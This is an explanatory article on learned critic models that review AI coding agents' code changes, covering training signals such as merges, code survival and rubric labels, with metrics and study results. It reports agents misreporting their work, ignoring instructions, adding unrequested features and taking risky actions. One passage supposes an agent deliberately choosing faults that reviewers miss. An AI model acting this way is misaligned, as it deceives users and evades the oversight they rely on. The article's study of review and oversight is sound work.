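# Learned critic models that review the code changes of AI coding agents

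## What is a learned critic of code changes?

A learned critic of code changes is an AI model that judges the changes another AI system makes to code. Its developers train it on records of earlier work, often including whether users accepted, corrected, undid or ignored that work. The critic returns either a number, such as the probability that the work will succeed, or written comments like a colleague's. Companies want such models because AI systems can now write code faster than people can read it. A critic can take over more of that reading if its judgements closely match those the user would have made.

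### From a request to a merged change

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (the source files of a project), edits files and runs commands to carry out a user's request. MIT Sloan distinguishes coding agents from autocomplete tools, which only suggest code as the developer types.

Suppose a user who runs a web shop asks a coding agent to add a list of orders to the orders page, newest first. The agent edits the page and reports that it has finished, but the list runs from oldest to newest. The agent has also added a button for exporting the orders to a file, which the user didn't request, and it ran no tests. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists misunderstood intent, scope creep and insufficient testing among the common ways coding agents fail.

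The core of the agent's work might look like this:

```diff
 def orders_page():
     orders = load_orders()
-    return render(total=len(orders))
+    orders = sorted(orders, key=lambda o: o.date)
+    return render(list=orders, export_button=True)
```

This is a diff, which marks the lines a change removes with a minus sign and the lines it adds with a plus sign. The order is wrong because the function `sorted` puts the smallest value first, and the smallest date is the earliest one. Adding `reverse=True` inside the brackets would fix it.

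A commit stores a batch of such changes in the project's history. A pull request (PR) is a proposal to add one or more commits to the project. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers then usually inspect the changes and comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the reviewers eventually accept or reject the PR. If they accept it, someone merges it, which makes the changes part of the project. Review serves to catch defects and also to keep a team informed about its own code.

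The trajectory is a much longer record than the diff. It holds the whole session: the user's messages, every action the agent took and the result of each. A trajectory can contain several rounds of work, so Wang and colleagues cut it into segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's declaration that it has finished. If the shop owner writes back that the order is wrong, a new segment begins. Both segments may contribute to the same PR, which makes it hard to tell later which one deserves credit for the merge.

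### Why review became the bottleneck

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal to double merged PRs per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the volume of PRs had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of PRs with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

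The share of PRs that undo earlier work did not rise at this company. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though the share doesn't reflect defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm would see. AI tools wrote about 90% of its PRs by the end. By comparison, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traceable AI use in 17% of PRs across 224 organisations at the end of its period. That figure excludes code from AI tools that leave no trace.

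Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of review had become harder, while 22% leaned the other way. In the full sample, 82% had already used AI to review code, but none of the four measures of AI review tested was associated with less difficulty. This doesn't show that AI review is useless, since overloaded reviewers may be the ones who turn to it, and most respondents thought it had made their own reviews better and faster. But it does suggest that having an automated reviewer doesn't necessarily leave developers with less to review.

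### What goes into a critic and what comes out

Critics differ in what they receive as input, which limits the faults they can find. If a critic sees only the diff above, neither the sorting by date nor the export button is clearly a fault, because both are sensible code and the diff doesn't include the user's request. Access to the whole repository (the project's files and history) can add some evidence, for example that every other list in the shop puts the newest entry on top, or that an export function already exists. Only the trajectory shows both that the user asked for "newest first" and that the agent never ran any tests. A good PR description, if there is one, could also supply the request.

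Trębacz (2025), who worked on OpenAI's code reviewer, reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that access to the full repository matters a lot in practice, but that the reviewer often still has to guess what the developer intended.

A scoring critic returns a number. For the invented order list case, it might return, say, 0.15, meaning a 15% chance that the work will succeed. Some scoring critics return more. The one that Wang and colleagues built for the OpenHands coding agent also estimates whether each of a fixed set of behaviours is present, so its output could include high values for "misunderstood intent", "scope creep" and "insufficient testing". Those labels narrow down what went wrong, but they don't identify the faulty line.

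A commenting critic, or reviewer, returns written findings instead. With the request and the trajectory among its inputs, it might produce these:

- `orders_page`, sorting line: the list starts with the oldest order, but the request was for newest first. Add `reverse=True`.
- `orders_page`, last line: this adds an export button that the request does not mention. Remove it or ask the user.
- There is no sign that any test ran. Add one that checks the order of two orders with different dates.

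The shop owner can act on these one at a time, or disagree with one, perhaps because the export button is useful. A score of 0.15 is less useful to a person who wants to repair the page than to a program that has to choose among eight attempts at it, because numbers are easy to rank.

Where a critic's training data comes from matters as much as the form of its output. Wang and colleagues used traces of real sessions and labeled the small share of segments where they could tell what became of the code. Other critics are trained without any user verdicts. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes a small critic that gives written guidance to larger coding agents and was trained on data from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Such a critic may be very good at its job, but it has learned that model's standard of good work. A critic trained on merges learns whatever leads people to merge code, which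 is also not quite the same as correctness.

### Tests, static analysis, prompted judges and approval models

Several older or simpler tools also check code, and the order list passes most of them.

A unit test runs a small part of the program and compares the result with an answer set in advance. If no test covers the order of the list, the shop's existing tests all pass even when the order is wrong. New work usually lacks tests for the behavior it adds. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) explains that public benchmarks come with tests that settle whether an attempt succeeded, while everyday development usually has no such tests. When a good test exists, its result is much harder to dispute than a critic's assessment.

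Static analysis checks code against fixed rules without running it, such as rules against unused variables or known insecure calls. The order list doesn't break any rules of this kind.

The closest thing to a learned critic is a general model prompted to review a change. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes one example, the critic in Google's coding agent Jules. The critic reviews each proposed change in a single pass and returns its objections to Jules, which revises the code until no objections remain. One sample finding reads "Output matches expected cases but fails on unseen inputs", a fault that passing tests would hide. The feedback changes what Jules does next, but it does not update the model's parameters. Even if many users reject the same kind of comment, a prompted critic will keep making it until someone rewrites the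 prompt or retrains the model.

The boundary is a bit fuzzy, because a general model has already learned a great deal about code and probably about code review. The term "learned critic" is best kept for a model that its developers trained to judge code changes. Trębacz says that further training gave OpenAI's reviewer much higher precision than the base GPT-5 model. Many organisations don't use a separate critic. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported by Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution.

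An approval model, by contrast, allows or blocks an agent's single actions, such as deleting a folder or installing a package, so that a user doesn't have to click "yes" each time. In the shop example, the agent only opened a file and edited it. An approval model would rightly have allowed both actions because they were harmless, and the list would still be in the wrong order. An agent might also delete the customer database halfway through a session and then submit a flawless diff, in which case a critic given only the diff would have nothing to flag.

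Trębacz therefore treats oversight as a set of methods applied at different stages. Code review comes near the end, before the output enters a larger system. Real pipelines combine these methods. For example, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a pipeline with fixed rules, a risk score, review by a language model and deterministic checks.

### Counting a critic's mistakes

Suppose a critic examines 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty. This 20% share is the base rate of faults. The critic flags 25 changes, and 15 of those are faulty.

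Precision is the share of flagged changes that are faulty, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of faulty changes that the critic flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The critic misses five faulty changes and wrongly flags ten good ones. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a critic that never flags anything would be right about 80 changes out of 100.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the same critic reviews 100 changes, of which only 4 are faulty. If it still catches three quarters of the faulty changes and still flags one good change in eight, it flags 3 faulty changes and 12 good ones, so its precision drops from 60% to 20%.

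Precision also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. The critic in the original example accepts 75 changes, 70 of which are good, so its precision is 93% for acceptances, compared with 60% for rejections. Wang and colleagues count acceptances. One of the critics they tested had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.54, about what one would get by accepting every change.

AUC (short for "area under the curve") avoids some of these problems for critics that give scores. It is the fraction of pairs, each with one good change and one faulty one, in which the good change has the higher score. The 80 good changes and 20 faulty ones make 1,600 pairs, so if the good change scores higher in 1,360 of them, the AUC is 0.85. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or on the score threshold for flagging a change. The accept-everything critic just mentioned had an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse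 than the 0.5 that random scores would give.

A reviewer's developers can trade precision against recall. Trębacz notes that GPT-5 produces a great many findings when asked for every possible issue, which raises recall but lowers precision. Her rule is that a comment should do more good than harm, counting both the time to check it and the harm from a wrong claim. If *p* is the probability that the comment is right, *D* the damage it would prevent, *V* the time needed to check it and *W* the harm from a false claim, the comment is worth posting when *pD* > *V* + (1 − *p*)*W*. Suppose that checking takes 5 minutes and a false claim wastes another 10. A comment about a fault that would waste an hour is then worth posting if *p* exceeds about 21%, but for a fault that would waste 10 minutes, *p* has to exceed 75%. A reviewer can therefore be wrong much more often about serious bugs than about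 style and still be useful.

### What oversight means for code

According to Trębacz, the aim of oversight is for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. For a single change, this means finding the faults the user would object to, whether the agent made them by accident or on purpose.

"Would object to" is a hard standard to apply because it refers to the objections a user would raise after understanding the change properly, and nobody records those directly. The shop owner may never scroll far enough to notice the order of the list, and so may never complain. People also object to things that are fine. Trębacz recalls several times when she thought a comment from the reviewer was wrong, and found only after an hour of digging that it was right.

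An agent might add an export button in a misguided attempt to help, or to get customer data out of the shop, and the diff may look identical in both cases. A critic can be useful without determining the motive, as long as it flags the button. But an agent that meant to do harm would have reason to choose faults that reviewers tend to miss, so a recall of 75% on accidental faults is only weak evidence of how many deliberate faults the same critic would catch.

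## What does user feedback reveal about a code change?

Developers of critics need user feedback largely because passing tests doesn't settle whether a code change is good. Nobody records users' considered objections, so developers work from signals such as star ratings, annoyed messages, merges, and lines deleted before a commit.

### Passing tests and passing review

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with the verdicts of the code's maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An attempt counts as a success if it passes a set of tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests from five AI models, most of which had passed the tests. They accepted each pull request or requested changes and gave a reason, without knowing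 whether a person or a model had written it.

Reviewers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided every merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

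Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the issue. Tests seem to make the opposite mistake, rejecting a valid patch, less often. METR had maintainers review failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue.

The size of the gap may well be different today. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise after a review. The maintainers also did not have their usual automated checks. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the AI patches easier to accept.

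The 68% figure also matters for critics, because a critic that learns from merges is trained on decisions that another reviewer might not make. Much of the disagreement was probably about the last few details, though, since the maintainers judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to mergeable.

### Ratings and reactions

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) invited users of the OpenHands coding agent to rate its performance from one to five stars. The invitation appeared in the chat window whenever the agent stopped working on a request, so each rating came almost immediately and applied to one segment of work.

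Across more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, only about 5% of interactions received a rating, which left 1,747 rated trajectories with a mean of 4.07 stars. Users who left ratings sent more messages than those who didn't. Chen and colleagues found only small differences between rated and unrated sessions in the other features they measured, so users who don't leave ratings probably run into much the same problems.

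Star ratings measure how satisfied users are at the moment they give them. The shop owner from the previous section might give five stars to an orders page that looks fine, and notice a week later that the newest order is at the bottom. Wang and colleagues list this late discovery of bugs as one distortion, along with surface impressions and accidental clicks. Ratings are also only weakly correlated with what users then do with the code. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.117 with pushing code to a shared repository and 0.101 with commits. Even the higher figure accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in ratings.

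Ratings are still useful. In a sample of 20 low-rated sessions, Chen and colleagues found specific problems, such as tests that failed repeatedly and missing dependencies. The differences between ratings and benchmark results are also hard to dismiss. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching kinds of task. Some of those user comparisons may rest on as few as 35 ratings, so no single one should be given much weight.

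A thumbs-up on a reviewer's comment is even harder to interpret. Loker (2025), in *Why emojis suck for reinforcement learning*, points out that it could mean the comment caught a bug, was clear, or just sounded friendly. Loker prefers to track whether the developer applied, rewrote or ignored the suggestion. The article promotes CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer with its own way of collecting feedback, but the ambiguity it describes is real.

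Since August 2026, GitHub has let developers give a more specific reason when they close a comment from its Copilot reviewer. They can choose "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". A developer who picks "Won't fix" may agree with the comment but have other priorities, whereas one who picks "Incorrect" thinks the comment is wrong. The resolution rate, the share of comments that developers act on, counts both as failures. Developers use these labels to judge the reviewer's comment, but the labels can also confirm a fault in the agent's work. If the shop owner marks "the list starts with the oldest order" as addressed, that's decent evidence that the agent sorted the list incorrectly.

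The choice is optional, though, and a developer in a hurry may pick any option just to move on. Developers can also be mistaken about what is incorrect. GitHub describes the answers as feedback for its product team and doesn't mention training a model on them.

### Follow-up messages

Users who never rate an agent's work still reply when something is wrong. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. It distinguishes three kinds of pushback: corrections, where the user redirects the agent or supplies missing information; rejections, where the user undoes or refuses the work; and failure reports, where the user says that something doesn't work. In sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, users pushed back in one of these ways in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%.

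Users push back far more often than they leave ratings, and they usually give a reason. But it is hard to work out what the message implies about the earlier work. "Newest first, please" means the agent got the order list wrong. "Take the export button out" means one part was unwanted. "Also show the customer's name" probably means the user had a new idea and isn't criticizing the agent.

The 45.7% mixes these to some extent, because Baumann and colleagues count a user who changes the requirements halfway through as correcting the agent. They also used a small language model to classify the messages. On 100 messages with human labels, the model chose the right category 67% of the time and correctly judged whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. Two human annotators agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94% of cases. The true rate could therefore be noticeably higher or lower.

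Wang and colleagues use a model to mark whether defined features of behaviour, called rubrics, are present or absent. Some rubrics label users' follow-up messages, separating corrections from changes of direction. Among the real-world segments in their outcome analysis, they counted 3,037 changes of direction, 1,088 corrections and 193 requests to remove or revert work. Segments followed by a request to revert had a success rate 13 percentage points lower than other segments. The difference was 3 points for corrections and 1 point for changes of direction, both small enough to be chance, and open frustration made no measurable difference.

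A user's correction can give accurate information about the agent's first attempt even when the final outcome is good. For example, a user who writes "newest first, please" will often get a working list a minute later, and the PR is then merged.

Follow-up messages also reveal faults that tests are poorly suited to catch. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat and other public logs, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%, for example by claiming success too early. Only 18% involved faulty code. An episode can have more than one label.

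To build this dataset, GPT-5.4 first picked out 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass removed almost half of them. One recurring problem was that GPT-5.4 had flagged behaviour as wrong even though the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. A critic trained on the unfiltered episodes would have learned some of GPT-5.4's objections as if they were the developers'.

The other big distortion is that users often stay silent. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes, and 91.49% of those required an explicit correction from the user. In the remaining episodes, the user may have repaired the code by hand, given up, or decided that it didn't matter, and there is no way to tell which from the chat logs.

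SWE-chat misses some failed sessions because its tool saves a session along with the code the user commits. If the user throws away all of a session's output, the session never enters the dataset. A model rated the sessions in the dataset 73.2 out of 100 for success on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6. *AgentLogs* (2026) avoids this problem by collecting 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agent from public repositories, regardless of how they ended and without requiring developers to opt in.

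### Merged and unmerged pull requests

Merging a PR is a bigger commitment than clicking a star, because the project then has to maintain the code. Merge feedback also arrives later, once somebody decides on the PR, and exists only for work that reaches a PR.

Many pull requests (PRs) by coding agents are never merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed PRs by coding agents in popular repositories, of which 61% were merged. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) finds that 46% of bug-fix PRs by four agents were closed without being merged.

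Agent PRs mostly go unmerged for reasons other than bad code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected agent PRs and labelled the reasons by hand. In 38% of cases, no human had meaningfully engaged with the PR before it closed. Another 31% failed for reasons to do with the PR rather than its code, such as being a test that nobody meant to merge or targeting the wrong branch. Only 22% failed because of the code. A critic trained to treat all 600 as examples of bad code would therefore learn from many wrong labels.

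A rejection with a written comment is probably a much better label. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which functional failures were the main reason for rejection among PRs with review comments. It also cites evidence that projects merge larger changes less often. Projects may have good reasons for this, but it means a critic could predict merges partly from size, without judging the code very well.

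Merges can also mislead. Many PRs at the company that He and colleagues studied had no human review, so a merge there doesn't guarantee that a second person read the code. Even a careful reviewer approves the final version, which may differ a lot from what the agent wrote.

### Which segment deserves the credit?

Several conversations can contribute to one pull request (PR), and users often fix the agent's work before merging it. If labels are based only on whether the PR was merged, every conversation segment behind a merged PR counts as a success, even one in which the agent sorted a list of orders incorrectly.

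To divide the credit more fairly, Wang and colleagues trace each PR back to its commits and each commit back to the segment that produced it. They then compute code survival, the share of a segment's lines that remain in the final merged change:

survival of a segment = (its lines that are still in the final merged diff) ÷ (all lines in its commits)

Both counts run over all commits that belong to the segment, and they include lines that it added or modified.

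Suppose the agent's first segment for the shop adds 50 lines, nine of them for the export button. The owner writes back about the sort order. In a second segment, the agent replaces the sorting line and adds a nine-line test. The owner then deletes the export button by hand and merges the PR. Of the first segment's 50 lines, one was replaced and nine were deleted, so its survival is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. All ten lines of the second segment remain, so its survival is 1. With merge labels, both segments would have counted as equally successful.

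The formula does not account for which lines matter. If the owner had kept the export button, the first segment would have lost only its sorting line and scored 0.98, even though the list was in the opposite order from the one the owner asked for. If the owner had also never noticed the order, the score would have been 1. The formula also has no lines to count when a change only deletes code.

To find out which segment produced a commit, Wang and colleagues search the output of the agent's commands for the commit's identifier, a long string of letters and digits. The identifier counts only if the output also contains the message that the version-control program Git prints when it creates a commit, the message it prints when it moves a branch forward to newer commits, or a note naming OpenHands as co-author. They then match the identifier, in full or by at least its first seven characters,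 against the PR's list of commits. If the evidence is ambiguous, they give the segment no survival label, because a missing label does less harm than a wrong one.

Finally, they compare each commit with the merged diff line by line. A line survives if the same text, with the same type of change, is still in the same file. Code that the user moves to another file therefore counts as lost, even if it was useful.

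This last problem may not be very common. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 cases in which their line-based method had recorded a deletion of the agent's code, and in 92 of them the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form. Their method compares the agent's output with what the user committed, before the merge. By that measure, users kept 65.4% of the lines that agents left them with. Of all the lines that agents wrote, including those they later rewrote themselves, 59.4% survived.

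The second figure was only 44.3% in the first release of SWE-chat in April 2026. Agents may have improved since, but the dataset also more than tripled and added many new repositories, so it's hard to say how much of the rise is due to better code.

How much agent code survives also depends on how closely users review it. Users kept 69.9% of the agents' output when agents wrote practically all the committed code, compared with 62.6% when users wrote part of it themselves. Baumann and colleagues caution that a higher share could come from better output or from less scrutiny. I suspect less scrutiny explains at least part of the difference, because the commits written almost entirely by agents also introduced about three times as many security warnings per line.

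### How much work gets a verdict?

Wang and colleagues split 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments. Of those segments, 9,750 (6%) have a merge label and 5,349 (4%) have a survival label.

Some of this scarcity is unavoidable, because many requests never lead to a code change. The most common specific request in SWE-chat is for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts. Other work never reaches a PR, or reaches one in a way that nobody can trace. Baumann and colleagues had logs showing whether a person or an agent wrote each line of committed code, but even they could match lines to sessions unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases.

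The labelled segments are also unlikely to be a random sample. Survival labels depend on traces of a commit in the agent's own session, and a user who copies the agent's code and commits it by hand usually leaves no such trace. The labels therefore probably over-represent users who trust the agent enough to let it commit, and those users may also be less inclined to check its work.

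## How is a critic trained when few changes have a verdict?

A critic trained only on merge or survival labels would learn nothing from the vast majority of segments, which have neither. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their critic to predict 24 rubrics for every segment in addition to success or failure. The rubrics include whether the agent skipped testing and whether it added something nobody requested. Another AI model supplies the rubric labels, so they exist even for code that never reached a pull request.

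### Critics that learn from tests

Earlier critics rarely ran short of verdicts because their developers used tasks that come with tests. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes an early example, built on SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks. The critic receives the problem description, the trajectory and the current diff, and estimates the probability that the agent has solved the problem. Its training set contained 1,318 successful attempts and equally many unsuccessful ones. *SWE-RM* (2025) follows the same approach with attempts from four collections of tasks, and trains a model to read a trajectory and answer with a single token such as YES or NO. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

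*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes an earlier OpenHands critic whose training uses the test result to assign a value to every step of an attempt. The last step gets 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and each earlier step gets 0.99 times the value of the step after it. In a successful attempt, an action 50 steps before the end is therefore worth about 0.61. Wang believed that, with enough data, a trained critic could generalise to coding work beyond the benchmark.

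Tests also make large training sets possible. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained a critic on about 119,000 attempts. For a small share of them, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue and explained what made the difference, and the critic learned to imitate these explanations. On the remaining attempts, the critic received a reward of +1 for each verdict that matched the test results and −1 for each that didn't.

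The finished critic was right about 78% of the attempts in the test set. That is only 12 percentage points better than accepting every attempt, since 66% of them had passed their tests. The critic recognised 64% of the failed attempts, while the base model recognised only 51 out of 14,704 (0.3%).

All these critics learn to predict whether code passes tests, so it was unclear how well they would predict what users do with an agent's code.

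### The 24 rubrics

To draft the rubrics, Wang and colleagues took random samples of real conversations and SWE-Gym attempts, and asked two AI models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, which patterns of behaviour separated the successful ones from the unsuccessful ones. Human experts then merged patterns that overlapped, split those that were too broad and tightened the definitions. They repeated this until the list stopped changing. It has three groups:

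- **Agent behaviour (13 rubrics):** misunderstanding the user's goal, ignoring an explicit instruction, not looking at relevant existing code, not asking about unclear requirements, misusing tools, repeating a failed action at least three times, too little testing, too little debugging, incomplete work, mistakes with files, scope creep, risky actions without permission, and any other fault.
- **User follow-up (9 rubrics):** the user's overall sentiment, plus eight yes-or-no features of the reply. These are a clarification, a correction, a change of direction, a request to commit or push the work, a concern about slowness or excess, frustration, a request to remove or revert something, and any other complaint.
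- **Infrastructure (2 rubrics):** a failure outside the agent's control, such as an outage at a provider, and a failure that the agent caused earlier, for example by leaving a server running that blocks the next one.

The infrastructure group exists so that the critic can learn to distinguish failures the agent caused from those it didn't. For example, an agent that stops because the disk is full is at fault if its own logs filled the disk, but not if the disk was full before it started.

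The model o3 labels every segment based on the segment itself and the user's subsequent reply, if there is one. It never receives the survival label or whether the PR was merged. Withholding this information matters because an annotator that saw a rejection might look for faults to explain it, and the rubrics would then partly repeat the outcome. o3 is instructed to mark a rubric as present only if it can point to specific evidence, and as absent when in doubt.

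If the user doesn't reply, o3 uses a shorter version without the follow-up rubrics. If the user does reply, o3 can also use the reply when judging the agent's behaviour. A complaint may reveal that the agent ignored an instruction, even if o3 would have missed this from the agent's actions alone. The critic is given only the segment, without the reply, so it has to learn to predict labels that o3 sometimes based on the reply.

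Other developers extract training signals from user reactions without building a separate critic of this kind. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes using these signals to improve a coding agent directly, and reports a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one private benchmark.

### Labelling the order list

In the shop's first segment, the agent got the sort order wrong, added an export button and ran no tests. The owner replied, "Newest first, please."

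At least three of the agent-behaviour rubrics apply. "Did not follow instruction" fits the wrong order, because the request specified the order. "Scope creep" fits the export button. "Insufficient testing" also fits, but o3 would have to decide that a 50-line change isn't trivial, because the definition lets an agent skip tests for trivial edits.

"Misunderstood intention" is harder to rule out, because the agent did misunderstand what the owner wanted in the everyday sense. But under the instructions, this rubric applies only when the agent pursued the wrong goal altogether, such as drawing a sales chart when the owner wanted a list. Here, the agent had the right goal and got a detail wrong.

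For the same reason, the reply counts as a correction. o3's instructions include, as an example of a correction, a user who tells the agent to sort in descending order instead of ascending order. A new request, such as also showing the customer's name, would be a change of direction, and a message that clearly does both can have both labels. The label "removal or reversion request" does not apply, because the owner deleted the export button by hand and never mentioned it.

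These labels contain more information than "success" or "failure", and they would exist even if the owner had closed the window and never committed the code. But they depend on o3 interpreting the session correctly. If o3 treated the export button as a normal part of an orders page, the critic would learn to accept it.

### From labels to a trained model

The critic starts out as Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about 4 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues added an output layer that predicts the rubrics and the probability of success together, using the same underlying network for both. If learning to predict a rubric teaches the network to recognise skipped tests, that ability can also help it predict success.

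The input can have at most about 64,000 tokens. The average segment has 38,000, but one in ten has more than 69,000. If a segment is too long, the software cuts off the oldest text, which is sensible if the end of a session is the best evidence of whether it went well. But a segment begins with the user's request, so the critic may have to judge the longest segments without that request, unless it is repeated later in the session. The critic could still detect that no tests ran, but it would have no record that the owner asked for the newest order first.

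During training, the critic makes its predictions for a segment, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce the error, or loss. The loss has roughly this form:

total loss = (rubric loss over all segments) + λ × (success loss over segments with an outcome label)

For a yes-or-no label, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy (BCE), which equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the critic gave to the correct answer. A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss. If the correct label is "scope creep: present", the loss is 0.22 when the critic gave it a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 when the critic gave it only 0.1.

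A segment without an outcome label adds nothing to the second term but still adds to the first, so the critic can learn from the 96% of segments that have no survival label. The training set has 150,290 real segments, each with at least the 15 labels for agent behaviour and infrastructure. That makes more than 2.2 million rubric labels, compared with only 4,266 survival labels.

The weight λ sets how much the success prediction counts relative to the many rubrics. Wang and colleagues give no weights, so their balance between the two is unclear. It could matter a lot, because a model trained with a low λ might learn to imitate o3 well but learn little about outcomes.

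The training data also included 4,238 attempts from SWE-Gym, where tests determine whether an attempt is labeled a success. The survival critic was therefore trained on almost as many verdicts from tests as from what users did with the code.

Survival is a share between 0 and 1, but a success label is normally yes or no. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to handle this. BCE-floor counts a segment as a success only if every line survived. BCE-round counts it as a success if at least half of the lines survived. The third keeps the share and trains on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the predicted and true shares.

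For the shop, the training targets would be:

| Segment | Survival | BCE-floor | BCE-round | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, with the wrong order and the export button | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| First attempt, if the owner had kept the button | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Second attempt, with the order fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

BCE-round treats the faulty attempt and the fixed one as equally good, which is the same problem merge labels have. BCE-floor separates them, even when the owner changes only one line out of 50. But it treats a segment that needed one small correction like one the user deleted entirely. It would also label a success as a failure if the owner only renamed a variable.

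### Results on real outcomes

To test the critics, Wang and colleagues set aside 1,547 real segments with merge labels, of which 1,083 also have survival labels. They tested each critic on the outcome it was trained to predict. The table gives the AUC, for which 0.5 is chance:

| Training | Predicting merges | Predicting survival |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym attempts only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real sessions added, no rubrics | 0.64 | 0.65 |
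| Real sessions added, with rubrics | 0.58 | 0.69 (BCE-floor), 0.54 (BCE-round), 0.51 (MSE) |

The critic trained only on benchmark attempts did no better than chance at predicting real outcomes, although it reached an AUC of 0.59 at predicting which attempts pass the tests in SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues conclude that success on benchmarks is poorly aligned with what happens to code in real projects.

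That is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment changes several things at once. SWE-Gym tasks normally consist of a single user request, so a critic trained on them gets no examples of goals shifting during a real conversation. It was also trained on only 4,238 examples. A critic trained on far more test results might do better. Hu and Chong had far more, but they measured their critic only against tests. The result is therefore good evidence against relying on a small benchmark-trained critic in everyday work, but weaker evidence that test results can't teach a critic anything about users.

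Most of the improvement came from adding real verdicts. A few thousand of these labels raised the AUC for survival from 0.45 to 0.65 without rubrics. Adding the millions of rubric labels raised it to 0.69 in the best version.

Rubrics lowered the critic's score for predicting merges from 0.64 to 0.58. For predicting survival, two of the three critics with rubrics also scored lower than the critic without them, and the third scored higher. The survival comparison is somewhat uncertain because Wang and colleagues do not specify which of the three survival targets they used for the critic without rubrics.

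They don't explain the drop for merges either. Merges may depend heavily on factors such as the project and its reviewers, and the rubrics may have led a small network to make less use of any hints about these in the session. Alternatively, the balance between the two losses may have been wrong for this target. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the smaller differences may also be noise. With test sets of this size, chance could plausibly move each AUC by about 0.03 in either direction, and by more if segments from the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Chance could explain the gap between 0.65 and 0.69, especially since 0.69 is the best of three versions, but the gap between 0.45 and 0.65 is much too big.

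Further evidence for rubrics comes from choosing among several attempts at the same benchmark task, where critics with rubrics did considerably better. This differs from predicting whether a user will keep the code.

### Is survival a better target than merging?

Wang and colleagues argue that code survival is a better training signal than merging, citing an AUC of 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merges. OpenHands gives the same figures in its summary for developers. But both figures come from critics with rubrics. Without rubrics, the AUCs are nearly equal, at 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merges.

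The two figures also come from different tasks, since one critic predicts survival and the other predicts merges, on partly different segments. A higher AUC for survival could mean that a critic learns more from survival labels, or that survival is easier to predict from a session. One could separate these explanations by testing both critics on the same outcome, such as whether an experienced developer who reads the change considers it good.

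Part of Wang and colleagues' explanation also fits their results badly. They suggest that survival works well because it captures partial successes that a merge label would hide. But MSE, the version that keeps the partial successes, had an AUC of 0.51, barely above chance. The best version, BCE-floor, discards them and uses only whether the user left every line unchanged.

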